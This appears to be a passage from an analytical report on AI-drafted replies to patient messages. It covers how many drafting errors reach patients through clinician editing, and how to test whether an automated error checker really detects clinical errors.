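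- If the six who noticed the error also discard the draft, seven used drafts remain and all seven go out with the error.
- If the six keep the draft and correct it, 13 used drafts remain and seven of them (54%) go out with the error.

Either way, the number of faulty drafts sent falls from 14 to seven. But the share of used faulty drafts sent uncorrected can rise to 100%, because the clinicians who would have corrected the errors discard the drafts instead. If Biro and colleagues' physicians had to work from the drafts, the experiment probably overstates how many faulty drafts would be sent in practice, but may understate how often clinicians miss the error in a faulty draft they choose to use.

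A hospital can't treat discarding and editing as independent filters and multiply their success rates, because both depend on the clinician noticing that something is wrong. The errors in used drafts didn't lead a clinician to start again, so they may be harder than average to catch by editing.

The experiment was also limited by its use of simulated messages. A physician who knows the patient may notice a wrong drug name that a stranger would miss. But with a full inbox, she may read less carefully than in a study where she knows researchers will examine her replies.

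The experiment also had no group of physicians writing without a draft. Some of the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis might have mistaken it for a stomach bug on their own, in which case the draft did no harm. That is less plausible for the typo, since few physicians would misspell the same drug in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that physicians often fail to correct a faulty draft, but not how much worse their replies were than those they would have written without one.

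### Three ways of answering the same question

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include unaided writing. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got three answers: one written from scratch, one made by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and one made by telling GPT-4o in words what to change in its draft. Two other doctors from the group then rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing how it had been written.

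| | From scratch | Direct editing | Editing by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Answers the doctor edited | – | 34 (24%) | 51 (35%) |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor edited | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

The answers that began as drafts did better on all three ratings. Starting from a draft can therefore be safer than writing alone, even when the doctor changes little. The raters may have favoured longer answers, though, and an answer nearly four times as long as the others is easy to recognise as the AI's. The questions were also general, such as whether a patient can swim after surgery, so the doctors had fewer facts about individual patients to check than they would in a patient portal.

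The result is weak evidence of how well editing works as a safeguard, because 110 of the 144 answers in the direct editing condition were the model's text, unchanged. The low number of harmful ratings may be mostly due to good drafts. To measure what the doctors contributed, the researchers would have needed ratings of the original drafts as well.

In the direct editing condition, doctors who strongly disagreed with a draft commonly deleted all of it and wrote their own answer. A count of clicks would include these drafts as used. If the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study could also delete a whole draft, some of the few who dealt with an error may have done so this way.

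### Why clinicians leave errors in

The ophthalmologists often noticed advice they disagreed with and left it unchanged. One would tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Some also didn't make small changes that would have adapted the answer to local practice. Because they chose not to make these edits, making errors more visible, for example by highlighting them, might not lead to more corrections.

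Whether such a decision is a mistake depends on the advice, since one week and two weeks may both be safe. But the doctors held text already on the screen to a lower standard than text they would write themselves, which is a form of automation bias. Another ophthalmologist worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

The doctors had time to read what they sent. Judging by the published averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited, and these drafts averaged about 357 characters, or roughly 60 words. At an assumed four words a second, reading a draft once takes 15 seconds, which leaves about six seconds to read the patient's question and consider whether the draft missed anything.

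Biro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may also have missed errors because most of the drafts in the experiment were sound, causing a "vigilance decrement", a loss of attention during a long run of good drafts. They didn't vary the share of faulty drafts, so this remains a guess. If they are right, clinicians will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

If clinicians checked drafts less carefully as models improved, that wouldn't necessarily cancel the improvement. If 20 of 100 used drafts contain an error and clinicians correct a third of those 20, about 13 faulty replies go out. If a better model halves the number of faulty drafts to ten, no more than ten can go out, even if clinicians stop checking altogether. But complacency could outweigh the improvement where clinicians currently correct most errors. If they corrected 80% of the 20 faulty drafts, four would go out,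 and if their correction rate then fell to 40% with the better model, six would. The rates in these examples are invented, except for the one-third correction rate, which is close to the average in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

Research on mammograms shows that automation bias can be strong in a different task, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

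A radiologist choosing a category considers one suggestion from a handful of options, while a clinician reading a draft has a dozen statements to consider, most of them true. The same review notes that fluent, confident text could make automation bias more likely, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

### What clinicians change

Most edits in the cataract study had little to do with correcting false statements. Sharma and colleagues sorted the changes into four groups:

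| Type of edit | Number | Share (calculated) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting redundant detail | 63 | 44% | Removing a closing line such as "consult your doctor" |
| Adding missing or local information | 43 | 30% | Advice to avoid sunlight and dust |
| Correcting wrong or ambiguous content | 27 | 19% | Changing "no" to "yes" on whether surgeons use needles |
| Rewording or restructuring | 9 | 6% | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |

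About one edit in five corrected something wrong or ambiguous. The share would rise to about half if every addition counted as repairing an omission, but some additions only adapted a sound answer to Indian patients.

Some of the corrections were important. One draft told patients to fast for six hours before cataract surgery. That suits a general anaesthetic, but this surgery is usually done under a local one, for which the hospital's doctors require only two hours.

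In an older study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, Shan Chen and colleagues, a separate team from the Stanford researchers, found broadly similar results for GPT-4's replies to patient messages. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 58% of the replies were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe if left unedited. If all the unsafe replies were among the 42% that needed editing, only about one in six of the replies that needed editing needed it for safety.

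Sharma and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that drafts can improve replies and that physicians may rely on the model's output instead of their own judgement. Both can happen in the same message if, for example, a draft reminds a physician to explain a side effect but also leads her to leave out a question she would otherwise have asked.

### What editing costs in time

In the cataract study, doctors took an average of 50 seconds to edit an answer directly and 52 seconds to write one from scratch. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts they didn't edit. At the Dutch hospital, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that physicians who rewrote most of a draft took longer than those who started with a blank reply.

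Timothy Burdick, a Dartmouth physician, describes the same trade-off. He told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but that a clinician who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time and energy than if she wrote her own. A hospital that introduces drafts to save time is therefore relying on clinicians to leave most of the text unchanged.

*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises Poursoltan and colleagues' findings on which edits take physicians the most time. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time overall because they were so frequent.

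An invented example shows how this can happen. A clinic makes 100 scheduling edits of 20 seconds each and 20 clinical edits of 60 seconds each. The scheduling edits take 33 minutes and the clinical ones take 20. If giving the model access to the clinic's calendar eliminates the scheduling edits, total editing time falls by more than 60%, but the drafts contain as many clinical errors as before.

### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure

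Hospitals can easily calculate how much of a draft the clinician changed, but a large change doesn't necessarily mean that the clinician corrected its errors. In Anna Reed's draft, one clinician fixes all three errors by changing "Angela" to "Anna" and adding two sentences, one about the flu shot and one about when to seek help. Another clinician cuts the sympathy, rewrites the explanation of side effects and drops the tip about food, which changes most of the draft but fixes none of its errors.

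Light editing is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that the draft was good or that the clinician didn't check it. Seegmiller and colleagues distinguish two problems a poor draft can cause: extra work if the clinician edits it heavily, and danger to the patient if the clinician sends its poor parts unedited. EditJudge estimates only the extra work, so a hospital couldn't tell from a falling estimate whether the danger had fallen too.

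Editing can also add errors. In the cataract study, nine answers that doctors edited directly contained informal phrasing, punctuation errors or grammatical mistakes. Telling the model what to change avoided those errors, but the model sometimes changed the wrong text. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. The doctors caught these mistakes quickly because the software highlighted every change.

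To measure correction, researchers have to identify the errors in the draft and then check whether each one remains in the sent reply. Biro and colleagues could do this because they knew which errors they had planted. In an ordinary inbox, someone first has to find the errors, and may miss some or flag statements that are correct.

Research on a different task, in which software listens to an appointment and drafts the clinician's visit note, has the same gap. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits and medications in 27%, while only 3% concerned empathy or politeness. Clinicians do correct clinical facts in these notes, but the study can't show how many errors remained, because the researchers sampled only notes that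 someone had edited and examined what changed.

Clinicians also differ widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain a 36-fold range, so much of it probably comes from specialty and personal habit.

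Human review can work very well when the reviewer has something to check the text against. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone reviewing dictation can compare the text with what the doctor said, but a clinician checking a draft reply has no original to compare it with.

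## Which errors reach patients, and how many?

An error in a draft reaches a patient only if a clinician uses the draft without correcting the error. Chen and colleagues compared how often each type of error appeared in Stanford's used and discarded drafts, and report the clearest differences.

| Type of error | Used drafts compared with discarded drafts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Incomplete response to the patient's question | −8.0 |
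| Lack of empathy | −4.0 |
| Another patient's data | −2.4 |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 |
| Missed escalation of care | +1.1 |
| Incorrect guideline or standard of care | +0.9 |
| Missed safety-net instructions | +0.4 |
| Omitted differential diagnosis | +0.3 |

A draft misses an escalation if it fails to direct the patient to more urgent or more senior care. It omits a differential diagnosis if it fails to mention other conditions that could explain the symptoms.

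The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle clinical errors, and they concluded that the results confirmed this. On their reading, Anna Reed's clinician would be more likely to discard a draft that began "Dear Angela" than one that got her name right but didn't say when to seek help.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Anna Reed's draft lacks a warning, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing. *For the record* describes the same problem in AI-written clinical notes. Chen and colleagues note that a busy clinician can find such a gap only by going beyond answering the message and thinking of the right checklist unprompted.

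Starting from a draft may also change what a clinician looks for. In the cataract study by Sharma and colleagues, an ophthalmologist writing from scratch kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" When editing drafts directly, the doctors concentrated on scanning long text for problems and made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions.

AI drafts also tend to leave out questions. Seegmiller and colleagues found that 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms and 30% included questions about medications, compared with only 2% and 5% of drafts from three small language models given minimal instructions. But 89% of the models' drafts included a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. A clinician might ask Anna Reed how often she has had loose stools and whether she has a fever before telling her to finish the tablets, but a draft that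 skips these questions still reads like a complete answer.

Better instructions can help with this. When the prompt described the themes of a good reply, the models asked about symptoms in 26% of drafts. Showing the models past exchanges didn't help, and they asked in only 1% of drafts. But more questions aren't always better. Lee and colleagues found out-of-place or redundant questions in 60 of their 201 drafts and useful ones in 43.

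Lee and colleagues also found that drafts more often lacked information patients needed than gave false information. Of 56 general-message drafts with faults in their information, 34 did not address what the patient needed to know and 11 were wrong.

Tests of AI medical advice show a similar pattern. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,100 tasks based on primary care doctors' requests for specialist advice. It counts harm from omissions as well as from bad advice. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models tested, including GPT-5.2, had a higher average score for harm from omissions than for harm from what they said. Neither benchmark tests replies to portal messages, but both suggest that omissions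 remain a problem in newer models.

### Do subtle errors really slip through?

The increases at Stanford are too small to show that subtle errors are more common in used drafts. Chen and colleagues don't say in their text whether the percentages are shares of drafts or of errors. An increase of 1.1 percentage points would be about 1.5 of the 132 used drafts, or 0.4 of the 36 errors in them.

The paper's other numbers are conflicting evidence about how Chen and colleagues calculated the differences between used and discarded drafts. In a separate comparison, they report 22.7% for ambiguous or conflicting instructions. This can't be a share of all 1,570 drafts, because that would be 356 drafts and the checker flagged only 307. It is probably a share of errors, and they may have calculated the differences the same way.

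But the shares of errors in each group add up to 100%, so increases must balance any decreases. The four decreases in the table total 16.7 points, and the four increases total only 2.7. Other types of error, missing from the text, would have to account for at least 14 more points of increase.

One reading is that the percentages are shares of drafts. In that case, an increase of 1.1 points requires at least two used drafts with a missed escalation, because one draft is 0.76% of the used group. Two used drafts (1.5%) and six discarded ones (0.4%) with this error would give the published difference, although larger counts could too. If chance alone had decided which drafts clinicians used, at least two of these eight would have been in the used group about 14% of the time.

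Chen and colleagues compared 59 types of error and picked out some with the largest increases, so a few increases of this size could easily be due to chance. The figure for safety-net instructions could come from just one used draft and five discarded ones. In that case, it would have shown a decrease if the clinician had discarded that one draft too.

Now suppose the percentages are shares of errors. Discarded drafts had about 2.5 times as many errors each as used drafts, so a type of error would be more common per draft in used drafts only if its share of errors there were more than about 2.5 times its share in discarded drafts.

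None of the four subtle types could have reached that threshold. If one of the 36 errors in used drafts were a missed escalation, that type would make up 2.8% of errors in used drafts and about 1.7% in discarded ones, a ratio of only about 1.7. There would be 0.8 missed escalations per 100 used drafts and 1.2 per 100 discarded drafts. The other three types would also be less common in used drafts, although the difference would be smaller than for errors overall.

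The results therefore fit the claim that clinicians filter out subtle errors less well than obvious ones, but they don't establish the stronger claim that used drafts contain more subtle errors than discarded drafts. The checker's weakness on clinical errors adds to the uncertainty.

There is also little reason to expect an error to be more common in used drafts just because it is hard to see. If clinicians never noticed a missing warning, they would use drafts with and without the warning at the same rate, so the omission would be equally common in used and discarded drafts. It would be more common in used drafts only if drafts without the warning appealed to clinicians for some other reason. Length is one possibility, since leaving out a warning makes a draft shorter and clinicians in New York tended to use shorter drafts. But if clinicians mostly use drafts for easy messages, missed escalations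 should be rarer in used drafts, because few easy messages call for urgent care.

### How many errors do clinicians send?

The Stanford totals allow a rough estimate of how many errors reach patients. For every 1,000 drafts at the sample's adoption rate of 8.4%, clinicians would use 84 drafts containing about 23 errors. The other 916 drafts would contain about 630. (These and the following figures are calculations, and they take the checker's error counts at face value.)

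In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 65% to 75% of the physicians missed each planted error. If clinicians missed the same proportion of the 23 errors, they would send 15 to 17 of them to patients. The errors are clustered, so they would probably be in only about five replies.

Even if the survival rate applies, the number of errors sent is very uncertain. Allowing for clustering as before, the 95% interval for errors in used drafts is about 13 to 42, which would mean between 8 and 31 errors sent.

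Stanford's archive held 146,681 messages with AI drafts, covering about three months. If the sample's low error rates applied to all of them, clinicians would have used drafts containing about 3,400 errors and sent 2,200 to 2,500 of those errors to patients. Many would be minor, such as a reply that was too short.

Higher adoption would increase these numbers. The next table shows them per 1,000 drafts at the adoption rates from other pilots. The lower figure in each range applies if the additional drafts average 0.27 errors, as the drafts clinicians already use do. The higher figure applies if clinicians pick the additional drafts at random from those they now discard, which average 0.69 errors.

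| Adoption rate | Errors in used drafts | Errors sent if 65% to 75% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4% (Stanford sample) | 23 | 15–17 |
| 12% (Colorado) | 33–48 | 21–36 |
| 19.4% (New York) | 53–99 | 34–74 |
| 35.8% (Afshar and colleagues' follow-up) | 98–211 | 63–158 |

The 12% and 35.8% come from the review by Hu and colleagues, and the New York rate comes from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. Afshar and colleagues had added 17 nurses to the original 27 physicians, so the 35.8% doesn't only reflect the same clinicians using more drafts. The table shows only how Stanford's error counts would change at these hospitals' adoption rates. The hospitals' own drafts may have had more or fewer errors.

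Raising adoption from 8.4% to 19.4% would more than double the number of errors sent, and could quadruple it. The increase would probably fall between these extremes, because clinicians would next use the borderline drafts.

### Why the survival rate is fragile

The 65% to 75% figure comes from a small simulation in which the physicians may not have been able to discard a draft. The planted errors were mostly serious clinical ones, while Stanford's list includes wrong names and a lack of empathy. Clinicians probably correct these types of errors at different rates.

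An average survival rate can hide which errors get through. Suppose 12 of the 23 errors are obvious and 11 are subtle, and clinicians leave in 40% of the obvious errors and all of the subtle ones. They would send about 16 errors, the same as with a uniform survival rate of 70%. But 11 of the 16 would be subtle, compared with about eight under the uniform rate. (The split and the rates are invented.)

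Some evidence comes from live use, though for a different task. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians wrote their notes, pressed a button to get advice from GPT-4o, and could then change the notes or ignore the advice. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 of these encounters found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. The clinicians had fully adopted this advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, or 67 of the 115 (58%).

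At that rate, about 13 of the 23 errors at Stanford would reach patients. The proportion could be higher for drafts, because an error in a draft stays unless the clinician removes it, whereas bad advice in Kenya had an effect only if clinicians changed their notes. It could also be lower, because a wrong name is easier to recognise as a mistake than a plausible but unsuitable prescription.

If only the survival rate changes, the Stanford estimate stays between 0 and 23. Adoption and draft quality can change it much more, as the table shows.

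### How serious are the errors?

The number of errors is a poor measure of harm, because a missed emergency and a cold tone count equally. If Stanford's percentages are shares of drafts, used drafts had about 16.7 fewer errors of the four obvious types per 100 drafts than discarded ones, and 2.7 more of the four subtle types. On these eight types alone, used drafts would be more harmful overall if the average subtle error did more than about six times as much harm as the average obvious one.

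Errors that are harder to notice could quite possibly do more harm. A reply that lacks empathy may upset the patient, but one that fails to send a patient with chest pain to an emergency department could be fatal. Some obvious errors are also dangerous. Another patient's data in a draft could lead to the wrong treatment as well as a breach of privacy.

In an older study by Shan Chen and colleagues, 7% of GPT-4's drafts were unsafe, and according to Hu and colleagues, these posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 84 drafts chosen without regard to safety would include about six dangerous ones. If clinicians filtered out dangerous drafts as well as they seem to filter out errors overall, they would use two or three, by this report's calculation. The study tested GPT-4 on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, so the unsafe share could be quite different in an ordinary inbox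 and with newer models.

Reviewers can rate severity directly. Physicians in the Kenyan study rated both how bad the potential harm was and how likely it was, neither of which the Stanford checker rates. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 37 raised major safety concerns and 78 minor ones. Agweyu and colleagues report that follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, so a potentially harmful error need not lead to an injury.

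### Errors in replies written without a draft

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write without AI, so not every error sent in a used draft is additional. If 65% to 75% of the errors in used drafts remain in the replies sent to patients, each reply that began as a draft would contain about 0.18 to 0.20 of these errors on average. Drafts would increase the number of errors only if clinicians made fewer errors than that per reply when answering the same messages alone.

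The Stanford counts don't cover the replies clinicians wrote themselves. If we assume those replies averaged 0.2 errors each, the 916 messages with discarded drafts would account for about 183 errors, more than ten times the 15 to 17 from used drafts. So when clinicians use few drafts, most of the errors patients receive could come from replies clinicians wrote themselves.

Findings from other studies conflict on whether clinicians are more accurate than AI. In the cataract study, answers that began as AI drafts received fewer harmful ratings than those written from scratch. In the Kenyan study, reviewers assessed 1,469 notes as clinicians had written them before seeing the AI's advice, and found safety concerns in 547 (37%). Omissions are not unique to AI, since the clinician had left out a critical differential diagnosis in 230 of those 547 notes.

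Ward records for patients with acute poisoning showed the opposite. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found an average of 1.38 errors per record for physicians, 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for DeepSeek. Most of the difference came from omissions, which averaged 0.68 per record for physicians and 1.45 for GPT-5.1. The physicians' records contained about as many fabrications as the models' records.

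The type of task may explain some of this disagreement. The cataract questions were general, whereas ward records and the answers to many portal messages depend on the details of one patient. AI drafts might therefore help with general advice about a common side effect but do worse than a clinician when the right answer depends on the patient's history.

The alternative to a draft can also be a late reply or none. *First, do NOHARM* includes a "do nothing" option in its comparison because inaction can cause harm. If drafts helped clinicians answer urgent messages sooner, they could prevent some harm even without reducing errors per reply.

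### Drafts that clinicians read and discard

A discarded draft can still influence the reply. Suppose Anna Reed's clinician reads the draft, dislikes its tone and writes her own reply from scratch. She tells Anna that loose stools are common, that she should finish the tablets and that she can come in on Friday. Like the draft, her reply doesn't warn about severe or bloody diarrhoea. She might have included that warning if the draft had. The Stanford analysis would classify the draft as discarded and wouldn't count the missing warning in her reply.

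The evidence that unused drafts influence physicians' replies is weak. Hu and colleagues summarise a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading messages and wrote longer replies, although the time they spent replying didn't change. These physicians may have borrowed ideas from drafts they didn't use, but the longer replies could also have come entirely from the drafts they did use.

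Even a small influence from discarded drafts would matter, because they contain most of the errors. If one in 40 of their 630 errors (an invented rate) carried over into clinicians' own replies, patients would receive about 16 more errors per 1,000 drafts, roughly as many as from used drafts. Discarded drafts could also reduce errors. A useful warning in a draft could remind a clinician to include it in her own reply, and an obvious mistake could make her check the chart more carefully.

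## What does the comparison show about an automated error checker?

Chen and colleagues compared used and discarded drafts partly to test their checker. They had expected clinicians to use better drafts more often, and the checker found about 60% fewer errors per draft in used drafts than in discarded ones. They describe this as "passing an essential sanity check".

An analyst can use this comparison to test the checker only by assuming that clinicians use better drafts. Using the checker to confirm that assumption would be circular, because the analyst would already have to trust the checker. If neither the checker's reliability nor the clinicians' preference for better drafts is certain, a single result has to support both claims.

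### Known-groups checks

The Stanford argument is a known-groups check, which tests whether a measuring tool gives different results for groups expected to differ. Psychologists use such checks when they have no fully trustworthy measure to compare a test with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a questionnaire about attitudes to the church, on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Going to church isn't the same as liking it, but the questionnaire would have been in serious doubt if both groups had scored alike.

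Using a draft doesn't mean the clinician found it free of errors, and clinicians discard plenty of sound drafts, so the checker's labels should match their choices only loosely. Cronbach and Meehl warn that too close a match is also a bad sign. A checker that flagged every discarded draft and no used ones would probably be responding to the clinician's decision in some way.

Passing this comparison is weak evidence that an error checker works, because groups that differ in one respect usually differ in others. *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, gives the example of a suturing test that actually measures sterile technique. The test would still pass, because senior physicians are better than medical students at both skills. The guide also reports that 306 of 417 validation studies compared experts with novices, and that 138 of those 306 offered no other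 evidence. Chen and colleagues had more evidence than the comparison alone, because they also had a physician label 100 drafts.

A prediction is more informative if it could easily have been wrong. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, which covers health questionnaires, recommends stating the expected direction and size of a difference in advance. Chen and colleagues give only a direction, so a gap of 10% could have counted as a pass too.

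### What could pass without detecting clinical errors?

If the checker had assigned its labels at random, used and discarded drafts would have had about the same measured error rate. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Stanford's, so the labels are probably related to something that differs between the two groups. That could be the number of errors or some other feature that clinicians like or dislike.

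At Stanford, a program that checked only the name in the greeting would probably also have found fewer errors in used drafts than in discarded ones, even though it would have missed every clinical mistake. Wrong names were 2.3 percentage points less common in used drafts, assuming the checker labelled names correctly.

A tool that only counts words could pass this comparison wherever clinicians prefer short drafts. As an invented example, suppose used drafts average 60 words, discarded drafts average 100, and the tool reports one error for every 200 words. It would report 0.3 errors per used draft and 0.5 per discarded draft, or 40% fewer in used drafts. The same tool would have failed at the Dutch hospital, where used and discarded drafts were about equally long.

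A more capable model won't necessarily solve this. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), a language model checked the output of a team of AI agents. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the model counted the report as the agent's own false claim. Three capable models gave the same result when scored the same way, because the problem was in the question they were given. The rate of these misjudgments also varied with the conditions being compared, so they biased the result instead of just adding noise. Similarly, if an error list counts harmless brevity as an error and clinicians dislike brief drafts, a checker that follows the list perfectly will pass partly for the wrong reason.

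### Why a pass doesn't make up for poor agreement

The physician's labels test whether the checker finds errors in the right drafts, but the known-groups check only compares group averages. If we randomly reassigned the 36 errors the checker found in used drafts among all 132 used drafts, and did the same with the 989 errors in discarded drafts, most labels would be on the wrong draft, and agreement with a physician would be little better than chance. The averages would still be 0.27 and 0.69, so the checker would still pass the known-groups check.

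At Stanford, fewer than half of the checker's labels matched the physician's, and the pass doesn't make those labels more reliable. This matters most if a hospital wants to warn clinicians about particular drafts, because each label then has to be right. A hospital that only wants to compare averages can tolerate wrong labels, as long as the checker is equally inaccurate for used and discarded drafts.

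### Good and poor checkers, careful and careless choices

Whether a checker passes depends on the clinicians as well as the checker:

| | Clinicians favour drafts with fewer errors | Clinicians ignore errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good checker | Probably passes | Probably fails, unless used drafts are better for another reason, such as easier messages |
| Poor checker | Passes if it catches the few obvious errors that clinicians reject | Passes if its labels follow something else clinicians choose by, such as length |

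A good checker can therefore fail the comparison. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test is poor, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Here, the theory is that clinicians choose the better drafts, and a design fault could be counting thousands of unread drafts as discarded. *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making*, a review of questionnaires about medical decisions, reports that more than half of those tested on such predictions had negative results, and suggests that researchers may often have chosen unsuitable comparisons.

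A likelihood ratio shows how much a pass should change someone's mind. It is the chance of a pass if the checker is good, divided by the chance of a pass if it is poor. Multiplying the odds that the checker is good by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a good checker passes 95% of the time when used drafts really contain fewer errors and 5% of the time when they don't. A poor checker, whose labels partly follow names, tone and length, passes 60% and 40% of the time. The hospital is 80% sure that used drafts really contain fewer errors. (These numbers are all invented.) Then:

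- Good checker: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77
- Poor checker: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.77/0.56, or about 1.4. If the hospital initially thought the checker was as likely to be good as poor, a pass raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 58%, and a failure lowers it to 34%.

The result depends heavily on how sure the hospital is about the clinicians:

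| Confidence that used drafts have fewer errors | Chance the checker is good after a pass | Chance the checker is good after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 58% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Validation of educational assessments* calls a failure "powerful evidence" against a test, which fits the first row. Educators can be almost certain that senior physicians suture better than students, but nobody can be that certain that the drafts clinicians use have fewer errors than the ones they discard. At 50% confidence, the comparison provides no evidence about the checker.

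In the 80% case, a pass also raises the hospital's confidence that used drafts contain fewer errors, from 80% to 93%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence about the drafts than about the checker. The check is much better at ruling out a checker that labels at random. If such a checker passed 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be about 15, and a pass would raise the probability that the checker is good from 50% to 94%.

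### Harder tests for a checker

Stanford's checker would almost certainly pass a test based on shuffling. In this test, an analyst marks 132 of the 1,570 drafts as "used" at random, counts their errors and repeats this thousands of times. Each draft keeps all its errors, which allows for clustering within drafts. On average, the 132 drafts would have 86 errors. An approximate calculation from the published totals suggests that fewer than 1% of shuffles would produce 36 or fewer, even if the number of errors varied widely between flagged drafts. Shuffling only among drafts for the same type of message would also show whether the gap depends on clinicians using drafts for easier messages.

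The next step is to run the same comparison with a word count. If word counts separate used from discarded drafts as well as the checker does, the checker's pass is little reason to prefer it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a team unconnected with the Stanford study, tested simple models that used only surface features, such as length. The models reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets used to test AI judges, including 67.4% of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, where guessing would get 50%.

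Hospitals should also test each type of error separately, because a checker can be accurate on names but not on missed emergencies. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), every model and prompt tested undercounted missing findings when the researchers had planted more than one in a report.

The known-groups check hardly works for subtle errors. If clinicians overlook these errors, as Chen and colleagues expected, a good checker should find little difference between used and discarded drafts, but so would a checker that assigned labels at random.

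#### Mismatched messages

A checker should flag a draft that answers the wrong message. Suppose an analyst pairs Anna Reed's draft, about loose stools and amoxicillin, with another patient's question about a sore knee, and changes the name in the greeting so it doesn't reveal the swap. If the analyst swaps many drafts this way, almost none will answer the patient, so the checker should flag nearly all of them. If it flags 25%, compared with 20% of the original pairs, its flags depend mostly on how the draft reads.

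The same test works with chart data, for instance by swapping in another patient's last clinic note. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that the information given to a language-model judge mattered more than which of three judges they used, although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that judges of AI agents working in health records needed the record system's responses to detect some errors, because the agent's final answer could hide them. A checker that gives the same labels whatever the chart contains can't be catching errors of that kind.

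#### Planted errors

Planting known errors in drafts is the most direct test of the checker, because it doesn't depend on which drafts clinicians choose to use. An analyst could take a corrected version of Anna Reed's draft, delete the sentence about when to seek help, and see whether the checker flags the omission. The analyst should also make harmless changes, such as rewording the expression of sympathy, to see whether the checker wrongly flags them.

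An error checker needs to be tested on both harmless edits and edits that should change its verdict, because a checker that never flags anything would pass a test of harmless edits alone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At comparable settings, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of small edits that should have changed them.

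Omissions are particularly hard to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best set-ups detected between 25% and 37% of the omissions planted in clinical notes, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 6%. Physicians in an earlier study caught a similar share, a quarter to a third, when reviewing without the source document.

Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. The same judge scored 0.94 on false statements the researchers constructed and 0.83 on ones physicians curated. Each altered note contained one planted error, whereas flagged drafts at Stanford averaged 3.3 errors. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a language model checked that each error planted in a medical answer was of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted the surrounding text. The researchers spot-checked the model's reasoning.

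A hospital could also plant the same errors in used and discarded drafts to test whether the checker detects them equally often in both groups. Equal results would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the errors clinicians overlook may be subtler than the planted ones.

### Tracking the ratio over time

A hospital with a checker could calculate the ratio of the error rate in used drafts to the rate in discarded drafts every few months. But a change in the ratio could come from the drafting model, the clinicians or the checker. The table starts from the Stanford rates and shows three invented changes, each of which raises the ratio to 0.62.

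| Change | Errors per used draft | Errors per discarded draft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stanford's rates) | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| New drafting model makes fewer obvious errors | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Clinicians choose less carefully | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
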